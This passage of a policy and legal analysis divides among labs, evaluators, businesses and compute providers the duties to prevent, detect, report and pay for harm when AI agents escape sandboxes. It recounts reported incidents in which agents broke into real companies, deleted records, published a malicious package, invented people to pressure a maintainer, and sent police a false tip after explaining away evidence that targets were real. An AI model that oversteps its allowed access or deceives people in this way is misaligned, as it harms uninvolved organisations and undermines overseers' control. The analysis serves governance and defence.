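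American negligence law may sometimes require a warning. Under the traditional rule, someone who realises they have created an unreasonable danger of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. The rule would therefore help a hospital whose equipment was at risk more than a company about to lose source code.

A duty to warn would not have helped Hugging Face much in July. OpenAI contacted the company soon after linking its agents to the intrusion, but by then the intrusion had been over for a week. A reporting deadline that starts when a lab learns of an attack gives the lab little reason to look for one, so a duty to warn needs to come with a duty to monitor.

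Hugging Face also had to make decisions before it knew who had attacked it. Cameron's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to decide whom to notify, and what to tell its insurer, while someone else has the facts. Cameron compares this to a 2023 attack on CTS, an IT company that served British law firms. The attack disrupted an estimated 80 to 200 firms, and those with their own duties to notify clients had to wait for CTS to establish what had happened.

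### Wider reporting duties

On 3 August, Hugging Face's Delangue called for laws requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Labs would have to monitor for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The July attack fits this description. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and lawmakers do not appear to have acted on it.

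OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring is expensive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing and delayed research. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warns that such costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. California could largely avoid this by limiting the new duty to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as it already does with safety frameworks.

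Arnold and Llerena want labs to report incidents that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures, even if nobody was hurt and no model was deceptive. To limit the reporting burden, a lab could send a short notice while it deals with the incident and a full account later, and it could combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports. They would also let governments pass information to vulnerable companies. That would help when one flaw threatens hundreds of companies, but when a lab already knows which company its agent is attacking, it should call that company itself, since a call takes almost no effort.

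### Emergency contacts

The caller needs someone to answer. Many companies already publish a security contact on their websites, and the registries that assign internet addresses usually list a contact for reporting abuse. Messages to these contacts may sit unread over a weekend, when much of the July attack took place.

Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs before allowing for holidays. At $200,000 a job, that is about $840,000 a year. A large lab or provider can afford this and may already have such a team, but a two-person firm can't. The provider should therefore take urgent calls about small tenants, since it can also suspend their applications.

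The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an agreement in 2025 under which leading AI companies share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also rent out computing power. Adding smaller providers such as Modal would be an easy way to build a list of emergency contacts.

Companies may hesitate to share details if doing so could get them sued. A 2015 federal law gives them some protection when they share information about cyber threats. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure companies' associations asked Congress in November to renew the law for another 10 years. Renewal would give companies one less reason to withhold information, but it wouldn't require them to share it.

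### Traceable agent traffic

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose ways to link an agent's actions to a person or company responsible for it. One method, which some commercial agents already use, adds a cryptographic signature to each web request so the receiving site can check who sent it. Honest operators can adopt this fairly cheaply, but it makes their users' activity easier to track.

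An escaped agent would have no reason to sign its requests. Once it controls a tenant's application, its traffic comes from the provider's addresses and no longer carries any signature added at the lab. Equipment outside the sandbox, at the lab's connection to the internet, would have to add any mark that the agent cannot remove, and even that mark would cover only traffic between the lab and the first outside machine.

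The first step could still be enough to identify the lab. Hugging Face's investigation found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If labs registered the outgoing addresses of their test networks with a trusted body, a target or provider could ask that body whether a suspicious address belonged to a lab and get an emergency contact. The registry would cost little to run. The main danger is that a public list would show attackers where labs test their most capable models, so the body should keep the full list private and only answer questions about particular addresses.

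### Preserved logs

Lowenstein Sandler recommends that companies using agents check whether they could reconstruct everything an agent did from their logs and distinguish its actions from a person's. It also recommends a drill in which staff do not know at first that the attack started on their own systems, which is nearly the situation OpenAI faced in July.

Providers also need to keep logs. Federal law lets American authorities order a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and they can renew the order once. But an order can't bring back records already deleted, and Modal keeps Starter customers' application logs for one day. Keeping every customer's full logs for 90 days would be expensive and would mean storing a lot of private information. A record of which addresses an application contacted, when, and how much data it sent would take far less space and reveal less. It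 would often be enough to show that a relay had attacked a particular company.

### Authority to shut a workload down

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required labs to maintain a kill switch and undergo annual outside audits. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the July incident. The audits might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test network, but a kill switch at the lab cannot remove programs that an agent has left on someone else's machine.

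Providers can usually suspend those programs, but they need to know whose request to trust outside working hours. A lab and a provider could agree in advance that the provider will suspend an application for 24 hours if the lab's security team sends a verified request with log entries showing the lab's agent in that application. The provider would then have to contact the application's owner and decide whether to extend the suspension.

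The tenants harmed most would be those whose applications go offline by mistake. The lab should compensate them when its request was wrong, which would also discourage careless requests. Criminals might impersonate a lab to take a competitor's site offline, so the provider would need to verify each request through a contact it had on file. Where possible, the provider should cut the application's network connections and save a copy of the machine before shutting anything down, because deleting the machine at once could destroy the only record of what the agent did there.

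## How the division changes when someone other than the lab runs the agent

An agreement like this works only if the lab's security team can see what the agent is doing. OpenAI's team was eventually able to in July because OpenAI was running the test itself. But labs also send their models to outside testers, businesses use them for everyday work, and anyone can download some models for free. In those cases, the lab may have only some of the records, or none.

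### An outside evaluator builds the test

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had started in test environments run by Irregular, which evaluates models for several labs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of what it called "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

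Irregular invented a company for the models to attack in one test, but the name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

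In September, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records.

Irregular built the environment and chose the company's name, so it was best placed to block the connection. But Anthropic had removed the filters it puts on its released models, and it could easily have checked before the first run whether the environment was sealed. Bringing in an evaluator adds a party that can prevent an escape, but the lab still has a duty to prevent one.

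Neither company noticed the January break-in for about seven months. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that such escapes happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that monitoring tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test. These are fair reasons for missing one odd command among thousands. But the models weren't meant to have any connection to the public internet, so an alarm on such connections wouldn't have had to interpret the commands.

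PyPI, whose position was a little like Modal's, did much better. Its security systems automatically removed the package, which had been online for about an hour. PyPI has an easier job than a compute provider, though, because the programs it inspects are public.

Anthropic identified the first three break-ins on Friday 24 July and sent notices to Irregular and the three organisations on Monday. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic could not warn the other labs that had used the same test, because only Irregular knew who they were.

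On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had got online during an Irregular test and "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to Shepparton News. CyberScoop reports that Irregular's tests also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular says all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue, so one badly chosen name exposed an obscure company to agents from several labs. An evaluator with many clients, like a compute provider, can correct a mistake for all of them at once.

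### How the labs described their responsibility

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it also listed precautions that Irregular could have taken. That commitment covers repairs to Anthropic's testing and leaves open who should pay for the organisations' losses. Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) still questioned Meta's containment and monitoring, and how it decides to test models with weaker guardrails.

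American law gives some support to Meta's position on payment. A company that hires an independent contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. But it is liable for its own, such as failing to check a sandbox it had reason to doubt, and it can be liable for the contractor's if the work is inherently dangerous. In the English case Rylands v Fletcher, the mill owner had to pay for his contractors' mistake. No court has decided whether a hacking test counts as inherently dangerous under the American rule.

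Anthropic originally described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It withdrew that view in September, after finding that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An evaluator can close a network connection but can't retrain the model, so the lab is responsible for correcting this behavior no matter who runs the test.

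### An evaluator that allows internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Irregular had left access open by mistake. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

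AISI had also switched off the labs' filters against hacking. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI therefore held most of the containment duty, and no misunderstanding reduced its share of the blame. It ended the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the activity had started three days earlier. It told GitHub, where the agents had been active, before it published its report.

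The labs still had some responsibility for how their models behaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). This suggests that the choice of model mattered as well as the open connection. The comparison is rough because the runs were not fully independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

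If the malicious code had done damage, its victims could have sued the British government in Britain for its employees' negligence. American courts would have been less promising. In 2017 a US appeals court refused to let a man in Maryland sue Ethiopia for infecting his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad.

Anthropic has since tried to settle some of these questions in advance. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. These organisations should block internet access by default, verify the block before each evaluation, tell the model what is out of scope, and use a live monitor that ends any run that goes out of scope. An evaluator that agreed to these practices and then skipped the verification could hardly claim to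 have misunderstood. The lab would still need to check that its evaluators kept to them, since Anthropic admits that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

### A business runs the lab's model

Suppose a travel company tells an agent to collect competitors' prices every night, and gives it a command line and unrestricted internet access. One website requires a paid login, so the agent exploits a flaw in the site to get the prices. The company chose the task and the permissions, and nobody at the lab knew about either.

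Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar behavior by Claude. In some cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool.

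Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model told a local police department it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and notified the White House and each agency involved.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The travel company couldn't do the same, because its agent has to read websites. But the company could give the agent a list of permitted sites, withhold the command line, and require a person to approve any form before the agent submits it. These are decisions about how to use the agent, so the company has the main duty to prevent harm.

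The lab can contribute more here than in an evaluator's test because its filters are normally on. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main break-ins. But filters designed to catch hacking might not stop an agent from sending the police a false tip.

Who can detect an attack depends partly on where the business buys the model. If it buys directly from the lab, the lab's servers process every request and the lab can look for signs of an attack. If it uses a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon runs the model and has told customers it doesn't share their prompts with the model's developer. In both cases, the business has the fullest record of what the agent did with its tools.

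OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for business customers leave much of the risk with the customer. They forbid using the models to break into computers and require the customer to compensate the lab for certain claims by outsiders. They also limit what the lab owes the customer, generally to about a year's fees. The ban is hard to apply to an agent that breaks in on its own initiative, since the customer may have violated it without meaning to.

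Like the AWS agreement, these terms do not bind the target, which could sue both the business and the lab. Under California's AB 316, neither could argue in its defense that the agent acted autonomously. The target would have the stronger negligence claim against the business if the business was reckless in the permissions it gave the agent, and against the lab if the lab knew the model tended to ignore clear limits.

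### What Article 25 passes along

Article 25 of the EU AI Act sets out when another company takes over the duties of a high-risk AI system's supplier. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. The Act calls the supplier a "provider", which doesn't mean a compute provider.

A business becomes the supplier of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one that is already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The business must then manage the system's risks, secure it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The original supplier must give the business the information and technical access it needs, unless the original supplier had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

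A recruitment agency that adapted a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would take over these duties, but the travel company would not, because collecting prices isn't a high-risk use. An agent's hacking ability doesn't change this, since the Act classifies such systems mainly by their intended purpose. Article 25 therefore doesn't cover many of the agents that could break into a stranger's server. It also has little effect yet, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk duties until December 2027.

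Even when Article 25 does apply, the lab keeps its separate duties for the underlying general-purpose model, including any duty to report serious incidents.

### Someone runs a downloadable model

The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it without Moonshot's involvement. In August the security firm Frontier Security disclosed that K3 had got online during a test of its defensive skills. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model used a connection left open by mistake to copy the answers from GitHub, and that it did not attack anyone.

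Frontier blamed the leaky sandbox and the model's weak guardrails. The sandbox software came from AISI, which replied that users are "responsible for configuring the tool to suit their needs", according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Cloud companies say much the same about their customers' settings. Frontier answered that it had not intentionally enabled internet access. If the software allowed access by default, AISI's argument is weak for the same reason Modal's would be for outgoing traffic.

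Once somebody has downloaded a model, the lab cannot read its records or switch it off, and the operator can remove any safeguards that came with it. The lab therefore has to do most of its work to prevent harm before release, when it tests the model and decides whether to publish it. In a test of Moonshot's K3, NIST (2026) found that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. K3 completed the simulated attack in one of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Although K3 did worse than those models, Moonshot can't withdraw it if criminals find a way to make it better at hacking.

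The operator has to contain the agent, watch it and warn anyone it attacks, but a criminal operator will do none of this. If the operator rents its machines, the compute provider is the only other party that can stop the agent at its source. If the operator owns its machines, outsiders have to rely on tenants' security settings, the target's own defences and complaints to whoever hosts any relay the agent uses.

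The operator should also pay, if the target can find it and it has any money. Otherwise the target might sue the lab. Licences for downloadable models usually disclaim all liability, but a target that never used the model hasn't accepted the licence. The target would have to show that releasing the model was careless, and the lab could reply that the attacker would have used another model instead. Even if the target won, it might struggle to collect from a lab in another country.

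European rules do little to move the lab's duties to someone who modifies its model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier generally becomes responsible for the new version as a general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

### The agent and the tenant share a provider

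Suppose the travel company's agent runs on Modal and takes over another Modal customer's open application. This does not appear to have happened in any publicly known incident. The duty to prevent it would be divided much as before, depending on whether the agent used an open endpoint or broke through the platform's isolation.

Detection changes much more, because Modal would know who was paying for the agent as well as who owned the application. It could compare the agent's outgoing connections with the application's incoming ones, and suspend both. After a complaint from the target, it might identify the agent's operator within hours, whereas Hugging Face had to wait until 20 July. Modal could also warn both customers immediately, although its privacy promises might prevent it from naming the operator to the target without a legal order.

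The provider's contract would also apply to the agent's operator. If its terms included an indemnity, the provider could demand that the travel company cover the target's claim against the provider.

Some companies, such as Google, are both lab and provider. If Google lost control of a Gemini agent that took over a Google Cloud customer's application, Google would have the duties and records of both. It could not excuse a slow response by saying it didn't know whose agent it was. Its staff might still fail to connect the two sets of records, as OpenAI's staff failed to pass on what they knew about the message board. Outsiders would also find it harder to check Google's account of the incident, because no separate provider would have its own records.

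In that situation the tenant would have a contract with the lab, which could leave it worse off than a victim without one. Under a limit like the one in the AWS agreement, a tenant that paid $50 a month could recover no more than $600, however much damage the agent did to its business. The target, if it wasn't a customer, could sue for its full loss. Another part of the AWS agreement makes customers responsible for unauthorised activity by third parties, but the tenant would have a good argument that this doesn't cover an agent Amazon itself was running.

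In the table, "firm" means that control over the systems makes it clear which party should bear the duty, or how the parties should divide it, even where no law yet imposes it.

| Who runs the agent, and where | Prevent | Detect and stop | Notify | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator, in its own test environment | Firm: the evaluator seals the environment; the lab checks it and answers for the model's training | Firm: the evaluator, and the lab if it receives the records | Firm: whoever discovers the escape warns the target; the evaluator warns its other clients | Firm: each is liable for its own carelessness. Disputed: whether the lab also pays for the evaluator's |
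| A business using a lab's model | Firm: the business limits the agent's access; the lab maintains its filters | Firm: the business. Disputed: how closely the lab or cloud service must watch | Firm: the business. Disputed: whether a lab that notices first must warn the target | Firm: the business, if careless. Disputed: the lab's share |
| Anyone using a downloadable model | Firm: the operator. Disputed: when a lab should refuse to release a model | Firm: the operator, then the provider if the machines are rented; the lab cannot | Firm: the operator, though a criminal won't | Firm: the operator. Disputed: whether the lab pays for releasing the model |
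| An operator on the same platform as the tenant | Firm: the operator contains the agent, the tenant secures its application and the provider maintains isolation | Firm: the provider, once it has good evidence. Disputed: how far it must search without a complaint | Firm: the provider warns both customers. Disputed: whether it may name the operator to the target | Firm: the operator, if careless. Disputed: the tenant's share, and the provider's unless its own carelessness let isolation fail |
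| A lab that is also the provider | Firm: the company contains the agent and maintains isolation; the tenant secures its application | Firm: the company | Firm: the company | Firm: the company, if careless. Disputed: whether its contract limits what the tenant can recover |
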